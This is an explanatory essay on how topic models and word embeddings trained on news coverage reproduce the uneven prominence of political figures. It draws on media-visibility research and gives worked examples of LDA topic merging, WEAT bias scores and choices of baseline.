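# How Topic Models and Embeddings Trained on News Reflect the Prominence of Political Figures

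## How models turn news text into topics and vectors

Topic models and embeddings turn large collections of text into numbers that a computer can compare. A topic model summarises a collection as a set of topics, each a weighted list of words or a cluster of similar documents. An embedding represents a word, sentence or document as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that items used in similar ways get similar vectors. Social scientists apply both methods to newspaper archives. Search engines and chatbots also depend on embeddings.

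Reporters write about a head of government every day but hardly ever about most legislators, so a model trained on their articles has plenty of text about the head of government and almost none about most legislators. A corpus is the collection of texts that a model trains on or a study analyses. An actor's prominence is how often the corpus mentions that person, party or event.

An invented corpus can illustrate the methods. It contains one month of a regional newspaper's politics pages, with 100 articles and about 40,000 words. The articles mention the president 130 times, the leader of the opposition 60 times and a member of a minor party 10 times. Two of them cover a local protest against the closure of a bus depot and name its organiser three times in total.

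### Topics

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) explains it through an imaginary procedure for writing documents. A topic is a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. A budget topic gives high probability to "tax" and "deficit", and a transport topic to "bus" and "road". All the articles share the same topics but mix them in different proportions. To write an article, one draws its proportions, say 70 per cent budget and 30 per cent transport. Then, for each word, one picks a topic according to those proportions and a word according to that topic's probabilities. If "president" has a probability of 4 per cent in the budget topic and 0.5 per cent in the transport topic, the chance that a given word in this article is "president" is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.005, or about 3 per cent.

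A topic model treats each article as if its words had been drawn from a mix of topics. Journalists don't write this way, but the assumption lets software work back from the printed words to the topics and proportions that probably produced them. An exact calculation would require summing over every possible assignment of words to topics. There are far too many to sum, so programs approximate the answer. The programs receive no labels and no information about politics. The analyst later chooses a name such as "budget" for a group of words that tend to appear in the same articles.

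The analyst also chooses the number of topics beforehand. Blei used 100 for 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*. In the invented corpus, this choice could decide whether the protest gets its own topic. With only two topics, the model would most likely assign the words of the protest articles to whichever large topic shares their vocabulary. With fifty, the protest might get its own topic, or the extra topics might just divide the budget coverage more finely. LDA also starts from an assumption about how common the topics are, called a prior, which can make either outcome more likely.

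LDA uses word counts and ignores word order, so "The president attacked the opposition leader" and "The opposition leader attacked the president" give it identical input.

### Word vectors

Word embeddings are instead learned from which words appear near each other. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced the two training schemes of word2vec, the best-known embedding method. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Each word's vector starts as a list of arbitrary numbers. The program then moves through the text and, at every word, adjusts the numbers slightly to make the words found nearby more probable. Close neighbours influence the result more than distant ones because the program samples the distant ones less often.

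After training on enough text, a model gives similar vectors to words that tend to appear near the same words. The names of the president and the opposition leader both appear near "announced", "party" and "vote", so their vectors end up close together, even if the names never appear in the same sentence. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) give the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", whose vectors will be close if both occur near "work" or "job", even if no text mentions the two together.

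A word must occur a minimum number of times to get a vector. When Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained skip-gram on a billion words of news in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, they discarded every word that occurred fewer than five times, which left a vocabulary of 692,000. Under that rule, the minor-party member's surname gets a vector, built from ten occurrences, but the protest organiser's does not. Their program also joins words that often appear together, such as "New York Times", into single units with their own vectors, but a discount in the formula excludes very rare pairs. A full name that the newspaper has printed only a handful of times may therefore stay as two separate words. Training also skips many occurrences of the most common words, which Mikolov and colleagues found sped up the work and improved the vectors of rare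 words. This narrows the gap in frequency between common and rare words without changing their order.

A real embedding needs far more text than one newspaper publishes in a month. Mikolov and colleagues' best model answered 72 per cent of a phrase-analogy test correctly after training on 33 billion words, and 66 per cent after training on 6 billion. Many researchers therefore download vectors that someone else trained on a huge general corpus, and inherit any imbalances in that corpus.

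### From sentences to clusters

Sentence and document embeddings extend the idea to longer text. Doc2Vec, an early method, learns a vector for each document alongside the vectors for its words. Sentence-BERT, now a common choice, passes a sentence or paragraph through a language model that takes each word's context into account. "The president attacked the opposition leader" and "The opposition leader attacked the president" can therefore get different vectors. But because the language model was pretrained on a large body of other text, the position of the protest articles depends partly on how sources other than the newspaper write about protests.

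BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) builds topics from document vectors, which it creates with Sentence-BERT by default. It compresses these vectors to fewer dimensions, because in very high-dimensional spaces all points are nearly the same distance apart and clusters are hard to find. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of documents and marks the rest as outliers. Finally, BERTopic pools the text of each cluster and ranks each word by its count in the cluster multiplied by log(1 + A/f), where A is the average number of words per cluster and f is the word's count across all clusters.

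The logarithm only mildly favours words that are particular to one cluster. Suppose the invented corpus forms four clusters averaging 10,000 words. The multiplier is about 4.4 for "president", which occurs 130 times overall, and about 6.7 for "depot", which occurs 12 times. "President" is about eleven times as common, but its multiplier is only about a third lower, so it can still head the word lists of several clusters.

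Three features of BERTopic affect how it represents rarely covered actors. First, it assigns each document to a single topic, so a paragraph about a depot inside a long budget story is counted under the budget topic. Grootendorst acknowledges this weakness and suggests using the clustering probabilities as a rough substitute for a mixture of topics. Second, it leaves outliers out of the topics altogether, and the only two articles on a protest could well be outliers. Third, when the user asks for fewer topics, BERTopic repeatedly merges the least common topic into the most similar one, so the smallest topics disappear first.

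The usual quality scores do not measure such losses. Coherence, for example, measures whether the top words of each topic tend to occur together, so a model that had lost the protest entirely could still score very well. On 2,225 BBC News articles, BERTopic scored 0.167 for coherence and LDA scored 0.014, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Mendonça and Figueira (2025), in *Modeling Political Discourse with Sentence-BERT and BERTopic*, applied the method to tweets by members of the US Congress. Running it month by month, they found 175 topics in 13,436 tweets, but none for January 2021, the month of the attack on the Capitol. The study used 40 of Congress's 515 Twitter accounts. These belonged to 27 politicians chosen largely from party leaders and the most active users, so prominence shaped the corpus before any model ran.

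### Measuring closeness

Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. If the president's vector is (4, 3) and the protest's is (5, 12), the products add up to 20 + 36 = 56, the lengths are 5 and 13, and the cosine is 56/65, or about 0.86. Doubling the president's vector to (8, 6) leaves the cosine unchanged because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

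Real word vectors often have 300 dimensions, and unrelated words have a similarity close to zero. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* reports that "scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart", and 0.036 with "instead".

An association test uses these cosines to measure whether one group of words is closer to some quality than another group is. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which *ML-EAT* (2024) describes as one of the most widely adopted measures of bias in computational social science. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelling it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT takes two equal-sized sets of target words and two sets of attribute words, such as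 pleasant and unpleasant ones. In that example, each target word's score is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant words.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there is one pleasant word, at (1, 0), and one unpleasant word, at (0, 1). The president, at (4, 3), has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them, so the president's score is the difference, +0.2. The opposition leader at (1, 1), the minor-party member at (3, 4) and the protest at (5, 12) score 0, −0.2 and −0.54. The two leaders average +0.10 and the other two −0.37. The WEAT effect size is the difference between these averages, 0.47, divided by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.27, which gives 1.7 out of a possible 2.

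The effect size would still be 1.7 if all four scores were divided by ten. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be large even when every association is weak. WEAT's significance test measures how often a random regrouping of the target words would give a larger difference. Four words can form two labelled pairs in only six ways, so the most extreme grouping would occur by chance one time in six. With three politicians on each side, there are twenty possible groupings. Tests on a handful of party leaders therefore have little power, whatever the size of the corpus.

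Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used vectors trained on a larger corpus, 840 billion words and symbols of web text. In these vectors, 25 flower names lay closer to pleasant words than 25 insect names did, with an effect size of 1.50. European American first names lay closer to pleasant words than African American ones, with an effect size of 1.41. Even in a corpus this large, several African American names were too rare to test, so the researchers deleted them and removed the same number of European American names at random. They warn that their p-values describe variation among words, since the tests involve no individual people.

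### Three meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three different things in this field, and each calls for different evidence.

The press may cover some actors more than a stated baseline, such as seats in parliament, votes or population, would warrant. Coverage skew is the gap between an actor's share of mentions and its share of the baseline. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coverage bias (unequal attention to different sides) from selection bias (which stories editors choose to run) and statement bias (journalists putting their own opinions into the text). Mention counts measure attention but not opinions.

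A model may then reproduce the skew accurately. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that the association of 50 occupation words with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those jobs. The vectors contained real information about the labour market, so the association was not a model error, but using such vectors to rank job applicants would be a problem. Many studies rely on this accuracy. Spinde and colleagues describe work that trains embeddings on a set of texts to study their slant.

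A model may instead change the proportions. It amplifies an actor or a view when it gives them a larger share than the corpus does. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites an example from image recognition, where models trained on gender-skewed pictures showed more gender bias than the pictures did. If an actor already exceeds the baseline in the corpus, amplification moves the model even further from the baseline.

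Two ratios keep these apart:

- **Skew ratio:** share of mentions in the corpus ÷ share in the baseline.
- **Amplification ratio:** share in the model ÷ share of mentions in the corpus.

A value of 1 means no skew or no change. Multiplied together, they give the model's share relative to the baseline.

Suppose BERTopic sets aside 20 of the 100 invented articles as outliers, and these contain 10 of the president's 130 mentions, 4 of the opposition leader's 60 and 6 of the minor-party member's 10. The remaining articles mention the three politicians 180 times in total. The president's share rises from 65 to 66.7 per cent, an amplification ratio of 1.03, while the minor-party member's falls from 5 to 2.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.44. This happens without anyone programming a preference for presidents, because most of the minor-party member's mentions were in unusual articles that the clustering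 set aside.

The way to measure a politician's share in a model depends on the type of model. In LDA it could be the probability of each name in the topics, and in a chatbot the proportion of answers that mention each politician. A single word vector has no equivalent share, so studies of embeddings generally compare strengths of association instead. That comparison needs care because, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out, embedding methods bring out associations much more strongly than raw co-occurrence counts. A stronger association in the vectors than in the counts may only reflect the greater sensitivity of the embedding method.

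### The choice of baseline

The skew ratio is useful only if its denominator is well chosen. Suppose the president's party holds 55 per cent of the seats in the invented parliament, the main opposition party 43 and the minor party 2, and that they won 48, 40 and 12 per cent of the vote. Equal shares would give each politician a third.

| | Share of mentions | Skew ratio by seats | Skew ratio by votes | Skew ratio by equal shares |
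|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 65% | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.95 |
| Opposition leader | 30% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Minor-party member | 5% | 2.50 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The newspaper gives the minor-party member two and a half times the attention that the party's share of seats would justify, but less than half of what its share of the vote would justify. The choice of baseline also affects how the clustering is judged, because cutting this politician's share to 2.2 per cent brings it almost exactly to the party's share of seats but further below its share of the vote. Neither baseline works for the protest, since protesters as such hold no seats and win no votes.

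Scholars of the press have not settled which baseline is right. De Swert, in *Where is the balance in the news?*, a doctoral thesis on television news, finds almost no scholarly basis for choosing one. Hopmann, Van Aelst and Legnante (2012), in *Political balance in the news*, describe two ways to define balance. One takes its standard from the political system, as when regulation prescribes how broadcasters should divide their attention, and the other from journalists' own norms about what is newsworthy. De Swert abandons the search for an ideal distribution and instead checks whether at least two sources from different sides speak in each news item. This test is easier to apply, but a backbencher who is never quoted would not affect the result.

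There are good reasons for unequal coverage. A head of government takes more decisions than a backbencher, and those decisions affect more people. If a newspaper gave every legislator the same space, its readers would learn less about how they are governed. *The Incumbency Bonus Revisited* (2015), a study of Danish radio news from 1984 to 2003, adds that governments attract coverage because journalists hold them responsible for whatever goes wrong. A high count of mentions is therefore not a sign of favour. In a sample from 2003, 49 per cent of the items were bad news for the government and 22 per cent were good. Outside election campaigns, more appearances by government politicians tended to precede a fall in the polls.

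Power itself could serve as the baseline. *Incumbency bonus in election news coverage explained* (2011) found, across five Danish campaigns, that the government was more visible when power was more unevenly distributed. However, power is hard to quantify and is partly a product of coverage. De Swert describes a cumulative inequality in which power brings attention, which in turn strengthens power. A baseline built on power would therefore treat some effects of past coverage as a justification for more coverage. It seems better to report several baselines and state which question each is used to answer.

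Similarly, a minority viewpoint, for a model, is one that appears in a small share of the corpus, however many people hold it. The depot protest fills 2 per cent of the invented articles, but half the town might want the depot kept open, and finding out would take a survey. Views go missing for reasons unrelated to their popularity. Spinde and colleagues note that newspapers report more often and in more depth on events close by, and De Swert cites the criticism that the norm of objectivity leads reporters towards institutional sources. Reporters also quote some lobbies every week that have few supporters but a good press office. Larger corpora do not remove the problem. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say their web text is "not representative of any one population".

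## Who appears in political news: evidence from content analysis

In content analysis of news, researchers sample news items and follow written rules to record who appears in each item, who speaks, and sometimes how favourably the item treats them. People used to do all of this by hand, but language models now do much of it. The resulting counts describe the text that a topic model or an embedding is trained on.

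### Which offices reach the news

*Does the Political System Determine Media Visibility of Politicians?* (Vos and Van Aelst, 2017) compared fourteen European countries, Israel and the United States. The study sampled three newspapers, two television news programmes and five news websites in each country, on 14 days over three months of 2012, away from national elections. Coders took at most five items a day from each newspaper or programme and three from each website, and recorded up to five actors per item. Individual politicians appeared 10,022 times.

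| | Average share of appearances | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 15% | Switzerland, 3% | United States, 33% |
| Other cabinet members | 31% | United States, 10% | Spain, 63% |
| Party leaders | 13% | United States, 1% | Greece, 28% |
| Ordinary politicians | 40% | Spain, 13% | Switzerland, 63% |

The 16 heads of government made about 1,500 of the 10,000 appearances. The average country had 23 cabinet members and 8 party leaders, so a head of government appeared roughly ten times as often as a typical member of either group. "Ordinary politicians" covers everyone else, from members of parliament to mayors. Hundreds or thousands of people in each country shared that category's 40 per cent of appearances.

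Sixteen per cent of cabinet members and 15 per cent of party leaders never appeared in the sample, including nine of the 19 members of the American cabinet and six of the ten British party leaders. A larger sample would probably have included some of them, since coders took only a few items a day. The study cannot give such a figure for ordinary politicians because coders recorded them by category ("member of parliament", "local politician") and not by name. It therefore measures the gap between prime ministers and legislators well but can hardly measure differences among legislators.

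The differences between countries mostly follow the distribution of power. Ordinary politicians get a larger share of coverage in federal states, and the head of government gets a smaller share where three or more parties govern together. Proportional elections also reduce the focus on the head of government, but most of that space goes to ministers and party leaders. Television concentrates more than newspapers do on heads of government and party leaders, which Vos and Van Aelst attribute to tighter time limits. Public broadcasters did not feature a wider range of politicians than commercial outlets, although Vos and Van Aelst had expected them to. A corpus of American television transcripts would therefore probably be far more concentrated on top politicians than a corpus of Swiss newspapers, even if both covered politics over the same months.

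The evidence is less consistent for politicians below the top offices. Vos (2013), in *Which politicians pass the media gates and why?*, reviewed 24 studies of individual politicians' coverage and sorted the explanations into who a politician is (office, seniority, party, gender) and what a politician does (speeches, bills, press releases). The earlier studies often contradict one another. Vos relays several reasons: many failed to control for obvious confounders, many covered short periods, and most looked at politicians' traits while ignoring the outlets. For example, membership of a governing party seems to bring extra coverage, but some researchers argue that the head of government and the ministers receive all of it and that their party's backbenchers may even get less coverage than others.

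Yildirim, Thesen and colleagues matched 600,000 news appearances by British and Norwegian legislators between 2000 and 2016 with the number of speeches each legislator made in parliament each month. Legislators who spoke more appeared in the news more, but each speech was associated with a larger increase in coverage for senior members and members of governing parties. In Britain, the increase was also larger for members whose constituencies are near London.

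### Before, during and after office

Reporters may write about ministers because of their office or because the kind of person who becomes a minister was already newsworthy. Data from a single point in time cannot separate these explanations, so *The Media Returns to Political Power* (Lippmann and Montalbo, 2026) follows the same people over time. It uses 489,283 articles from *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *Libération*, covering 215 people who first became French ministers between 1997 and 2017 and 1,379 members of parliament who never did. The articles run from a year before each person took up the post to five years after.

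The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a new minister's coverage with the change over the same months for legislators who were about as visible before the appointment. The two groups' coverage moved in parallel during the year before the appointment, which supports the comparison. After the appointment, ministers' mentions peaked at six or seven times the level that the comparison implies they would otherwise have had, then settled at about twice that level.

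Lippmann and Montalbo then looked at the two years after ministers left the government. Former ministers still received about twice as many mentions as comparable legislators, but the number of articles in which they were the main figure or expressed personal views fell back within a few months. Most of the extra coverage was therefore tied to the office, though some of the name recognition stayed with the person. Ministers in this sample spent an average of 26 months in government. Because an archive keeps old coverage, those months may supply most of the text about them in a training corpus that pools twenty years of articles.

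Lippmann and Montalbo also used a language model, GPT-4o Mini, to classify each article as positive, neutral or negative towards the politician. The share of positive articles rose from 15–20 per cent before appointment to nearly 30 per cent afterwards, and stayed clearly above the comparison group's for about 20 months. This difference disappeared after ministers left office. Newspapers on the opposite side of politics from the minister also became more positive, so partisan loyalty does not explain the rise.

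Most of the improvement came in articles that reported what the minister thought. Lippmann and Montalbo interpret this as a mild form of media capture, in which journalists soften their tone to keep access to a valuable source. The pattern fits that interpretation but does not prove it, because an article about a minister's own announcement repeats the minister's favourable description of it, and a classifier may score that description as the newspaper's tone. Even with the larger positive share, about 70 per cent of the articles were neutral or negative, which is compatible with the Danish radio study's finding that bad news for the government outnumbered good.

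### Attention without high office

Extreme opinions can also attract coverage. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes a 2017 study by Michael Wagner and Mike Gruszczynski of 242,030 *New York Times* articles on members of Congress between 1993 and 2013. They placed each member on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Members with the most extreme views received more than three times as much coverage as moderates in the House and more than twice as much in the Senate. Far-right Republicans generally received more coverage than far-left Democrats.

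Party leaders and committee chairs in the House still got more mentions in the *Times*, but in the Senate neither position seemed to make a difference. The study also used 1,680 segments from the NBC and CBS evening news during the last of these Congresses. Extreme members of the House again got more attention there, but extreme and moderate senators appeared at about the same rate. Senators who chaired committees appeared less often than other senators.

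Vos and Van Aelst offer a way to reconcile this with the extra coverage that high office brings. Leading politicians have habitual access to the news, whereas ordinary ones have to earn it by challenging those in power, doing something unexpected or making extreme claims. A House member is one of 435, so taking a provocative position may be the easiest way to stand out. On this account, office explains most of the gap in coverage between a president and a legislator, and extremity explains part of the gap between two legislators. The explanation is plausible, but the findings don't test it, and they come from one newspaper and two broadcasters in one country. If they hold more widely, a corpus of political news over-represents each party's more extreme members, and what a model learns about "Republican" or "Democrat" comes disproportionately from coverage of members whom many of their colleagues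 disagree with.

### Whose voice the news reports

An article can name people without reporting their views. In *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting*, Samir, Dhillon and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in 4,000 Canadian articles from 235 outlets about deaths involving the police since 2000. They gave every paragraph one of three labels. "Bureaucrat" paragraphs give the views of officials (the police and their unions, oversight agencies, coroners, prosecutors or elected politicians). "Civilian" paragraphs give the views of relatives, their lawyers, neighbours, witnesses or campaign groups. "Context" paragraphs give no one's views. For example, a sentence explaining that an agency investigates all such deaths is context, while a sentence reporting the agency's conclusion is an official viewpoint.

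In the median article, officials' views took up 33.3 per cent of the passages and civilians' views 11.8 per cent. The civilian share rose sharply from 2020, reached 30 per cent in 2023 and then fell back towards its earlier level. Samir and colleagues connect the rise to national scrutiny of the police, although the timing alone cannot establish the cause. The officials' share ranged only from 31 to 35 per cent among the five largest outlets, but the civilian share varied widely, from 23.2 per cent in the median *Toronto Star* article to 2.5 per cent at CTV and zero at Global News. CTV and Global News publish shorter, faster reports, and police press releases are often available before grieving families are ready to speak.

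A fine-tuned language model assigned the labels. On 25 articles that a researcher had coded by hand, it scored 0.76 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It seldom confused officials with civilians. Most of its mistakes involved confusing a viewpoint with context, and its proportions came within about a percentage point of the hand-coded ones. The labels record who is speaking, not which side they take. Some witnesses defend the police, and an oversight agency can recommend charges. The three-to-one ratio therefore measures how much coverage each group's views get, and only indirectly the balance of opinion about the deaths.

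The official passages also differ in language, typically using procedural words such as "designate" and "assign", while civilians speak of grief, anger and justice. A topic model could therefore separate the two vocabularies into a large procedural topic and a much smaller one about mourning.

Journalists' questions are another indication of who is at the centre of a story. *Politics of Questions in News* (Bros, Barbini and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.2 million French-language articles from January 2023 to June 2024, drawn from 24 outlets serving France, Switzerland, Belgium, Canada, Senegal and other parts of Africa. Software found 760,182 sentences that ask or raise a question. Of these, 58.5 per cent mention a named person and 43.7 per cent an organisation, but only 2.7 per cent mention a public or audience and 0.3 per cent a general social group.

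Journalists also answer 80.3 per cent of the questions themselves, in the article's own narration. Sources answer 15.4 per cent through quotations or reported speech, and 4.4 per cent go unanswered. In hyper-local outlets, sources answer more of the questions, about 20 per cent.

The software looked for names in the sentences around a question as well as in the question itself, and Bros and colleagues warn that a person named there is not necessarily the one the journalist is questioning. Footballers such as Kylian Mbappé appear among the most frequent names alongside Emmanuel Macron, so the figures describe news in general and not only politics. The study ran its name search only on questions and their answers, with no matching figures for ordinary sentences, so it cannot show whether questions focus on named individuals more than the rest of the article does. The software also counts as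 an answer any later passage that resembles the question closely enough, so the 95.6 per cent answer rate is an upper bound.

News articles quote few women on almost every subject. In *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026) used data on quotations in Canadian news from 2019 to 2024. They calculated women's share of the quotes in each article, then averaged those shares by year for each combination of 15 topics and 11 world regions covered in the articles. A statistical model sorted these averages into three groups, in which women supplied an average of 19, 25 and 31 per cent of quotes. The middle group contained 84 per cent of the averages. Women's share varied more by topic than by region. It was highest in health and culture, and among the lowest in sport.

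Of the 165 combinations, 86.1 per cent stayed low throughout the six years, 7.9 per cent improved and 6.1 per cent fluctuated. The threshold for "improving" was a rise of more than one percentage point a year, so a slower rise would count as no change. The threshold is defensible because a topic that starts at 25 per cent and rises one point a year would need 25 years to reach parity. Averaging by article gives a report with one quotation the same weight as a report with ten.

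These figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from journalists' choices and how much from men holding more of the positions that journalists turn to for comment. French data on ministers help a little to separate the two. Before their appointment, about 65 per cent of the men were mentioned at least once in a given month, against 35 to 40 per cent of the women. Lippmann and Montalbo found that career differences could account for at most 30 per cent of that gap. In the first month after appointment, nearly all ministers of both sexes appeared. The proportion then fell gradually for both, and the gap stayed closed for about four years. High office therefore seems to remove a disadvantage in visibility that experience alone does not. But names mentioned equally often can still appear among different words. In the first month, coverage of the women was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely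 than coverage of the men to mention their clothes or appearance, and the difference was similar for mentions of their children.

### Indexing: opinions follow elite disagreement

Officials' dominance as sources matters more when they agree, because reporters then have fewer sides to quote. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which predicts that journalists at leading news organisations adjust the range of opinions they report to the range in mainstream government debate. Under this hypothesis, opinions from outside government appear mainly when someone powerful already holds them, and the reported range narrows when politicians agree, regardless of what the public thinks.

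Bennett illustrates the idea with El Salvador. In the early 1980s Congress argued over human rights abuses there, and American television covered them. After El Salvador's 1984 election, Congress settled on supporting the new president, and most of the media dropped the story, although many of the conditions had not changed. When Bennett raised this with Tom Brokaw, NBC's evening news anchor, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had stopped debating the issue.

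Bennett limited the hypothesis to leading national outlets and routine policy coverage, and said it applies less to elections. Under the hypothesis, journalists take the range of views they report from prominent officials and powerful blocs, not from the most isolated or extreme members of government. This is hard to reconcile with the heavy coverage of extreme members of Congress, unless those members were influential or reporters named them without treating their views as credible. People with views outside the official range do get covered when they protest or break the law, but usually negatively. Bennett considers it reasonable for journalists to favour elected officials, except when the officials' debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or their own conduct is in doubt.

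To test the idea, Bennett compared opinion articles on Nicaragua in the *New York Times* from 1983 to 1986 with the opinions of members of Congress. Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, report that the two correlated at between 0.63 and 0.76 across 17 periods. They also point out that Bennett took the opinions of Congress from the newspaper's own index, so a distorted account of Congress would have produced a false match. They add that members of Congress might have been following the press, and that Nicaragua might have been unusual.

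Zaller and Chiu therefore measured opinion in Congress independently, from votes and floor speeches, and compared it with coverage in *Time* and *Newsweek*. For each foreign policy crisis, three coders rated 25 paragraphs as favouring military assertiveness, opposing it or neither. Across 35 crises between 1945 and 1991, the correlation was 0.63, almost the same as Bennett's lower figure. This method deals with the first and third weaknesses but not the second, because the correlation could mean that the press follows Congress or that Congress follows the press. When Zaller and Chiu added seven crises from the 1990s, they found that the media were more independent of Congress and the president than during the Cold War, though not necessarily of officials in general.

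*Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of coverage of a crisis over Libya, raises a deeper objection, which is that "index" can mean either a proportional or a parametric standard, and the two predict very different results. If 90 of 100 legislators support an air strike and 10 oppose it, the proportional standard predicts that opponents will get about a tenth of the coverage. Under the parametric standard, official debate sets only the outer limits of coverage, so opponents could get half of it. The study found that journalists marginalised some American leaders, overemphasised others and sought out foreign critics to supply opposition that was scarce at home. Reporters evidently use some judgement of their own, so the balance of opinion in a news corpus need not match the balance in the legislature.

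The evidence supports a loose version of indexing better than a strict one. Disagreement among the powerful widens the range of opinions reported, but it does not determine how much of the coverage each opinion gets. Even under the loose version, a viewpoint can become rare in the news used to train a model because politicians have stopped arguing about it, even though as many people hold it as before.

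### What the counts leave out

Mention counts do not measure tone. University of Colorado Boulder's *Selling anger* (2025) describes a study of American cable news in which Fox covered Democrats 60 per cent of the time in 2024, while MSNBC did the reverse. Fox's sister channel, Fox Business, also covered Democrats more often than Republicans, but more negatively, so a higher mention count does not necessarily indicate favourable coverage. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of what to cover and how to frame it as separate sources of bias, and use language models to annotate incoming news at scale.

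A count also cannot settle whether coverage is fair, because that depends on the baseline. Women's 25 per cent share of quotes is far below their share of the population, but it might be close to their share of the executives and generals whom reporters call about business and war. Similarly, the police may be the only people who can say what happened on the day of a shooting, which justifies quoting them first but hardly explains why an article months later still quotes nobody else.

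Finally, these studies measure coverage in different units from those a model trains on. Vos and Van Aelst counted appearances, Lippmann and Montalbo articles, Samir and colleagues paragraphs, and Habereder and colleagues shares of quotations. An article that names a minister twelve times is one article in the French data but gives word2vec twelve training examples, and each "she" or "the minister" adds nothing to the vector for the surname. The surrounding words matter as much as the number of mentions. Suppose a newspaper mentions two backbenchers 50 times each, one always in lists of how members voted and the other in stories about hospitals, rents and a court case. The first name's vector would lie close to those of the other names on the lists, while the second's would reflect the vocabulary of all three subjects.

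## Why mention counts matter: the mathematics

Uneven coverage affects topic models and word vectors differently. A topic model fits the whole corpus with a limited number of topics, so the larger a subject's share of the corpus, the more a good fit to that subject improves the overall fit. The formula behind word vectors divides by the number of mentions, so share largely cancels out. The quality of a name's vector depends instead on whether the name occurs often enough for its neighbouring words to be a reliable sample. A bigger archive with the same mix of stories can therefore improve a backbencher's vector without producing a separate topic for the backbencher's party.

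### How two parties end up in one topic

Software that fits a topic model looks for the topics that make the words of the corpus most probable. The logarithm of this probability, called the log-likelihood, is a sum with one term for each document, so a slightly better fit to many documents can outweigh a much worse fit to a few. Zuo, Zhao and Xu (2014) observe in *Word Network Topic Model* that models built on this principle tend to sacrifice rare topics.

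*A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues, 2014) gives an example simple enough to work out by hand. A collection contains documents in English, French and Spanish. Each language has 20 equally common words, and the languages share no words. Each document consists of ten words drawn at random from one language. If the analyst asks for three topics, the obvious answer is one per language. The alternative puts French and Spanish in one topic and splits English into two "dialects".

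Merging the French and Spanish topics halves the probability of each French or Spanish word within its topic, from 1/20 to 1/40. Each document has ten words, so the log probability of every French or Spanish document falls by 10 ln 2, or about 6.9.

Splitting English into two dialects brings a small gain because random documents differ, if only by chance. About 60 per cent of the English documents happen not to contain a given English word, such as "table". One dialect can cover these documents, dropping "table" and making the other 19 words slightly more probable. The other dialect covers the remaining 40 per cent and raises the probability of "table" from 5 to about 12.5 per cent. The average English document gains 0.476 from this split.

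The wrong answer therefore fits better once English documents make up more than 93.6 per cent of the collection, because 0.476 times their share then exceeds 6.9 times the share of all other documents.

The same sums apply to politics. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 headlines of ten words each: 940 about the president, 30 about a farmers' party and 30 about a regional party. Each subject has its own 20 words. Merging the parties into one topic worsens the model's fit by 60 × 6.93 = 416, while splitting the president into two topics improves it by 940 × 0.476 = 447. The best-fitting model with three topics therefore has two on the president and one on both parties, which mixes milk prices with regional autonomy. With 930 headlines on the president and 70 on the parties, merging worsens the fit by 485 and splitting improves it by only 443, so each party has its own topic.

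The figure of 94 per cent assumes either LDA with a symmetric prior or PLSA, an older method that has no prior on the mixture of topics. It also depends heavily on document length, because the penalty for merging grows with every extra word while the gain from splitting stays between about 0.3 and 0.5 per document. For articles of 400 words, the penalty is 277 per article, and the wrong model would score higher only if the two parties together accounted for less than about one article in 600. Chance differences are therefore a danger mainly for collections of headlines, tweets and other very short texts.

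### When the large subject has real parts

Coverage of a president also varies for reasons other than chance. Articles about summits and articles about the budget use partly different words, so splitting them into separate topics brings a much larger gain. Lancichinetti and colleagues also work out this case, assuming the analyst has asked for one topic too few.

Suppose the president fills half the corpus, and these articles divide equally between summits and the budget. The two kinds of article use 1,000 different words in all. They share 900, and each has 50 of its own. The corpus also covers several small parties, each with a separate vocabulary. With one topic too few, the model must either treat the president as a single topic or merge two of the parties. It merges the parties if their combined share of the corpus is smaller than

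president's share × own words ÷ (own words + shared words).

In this example, that is 0.5 × 50/950, or 2.6 per cent. The model would put two parties with 1.2 per cent of the articles each into one topic, although they have no words in common, and would separate two kinds of presidential story that share most of their words.

Longer articles do not prevent this, because the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to length, and neither do more articles, because the formula contains only shares. The variety of the president's coverage matters as much as its volume. If a quarter of the words in each kind of presidential story were unique to that kind, the threshold would rise to 12.5 per cent, and the model would merge two parties with 6 per cent each. A head of government comments on almost everything, so this condition is easier to meet in a real newspaper than the 94 per cent in the first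 example.

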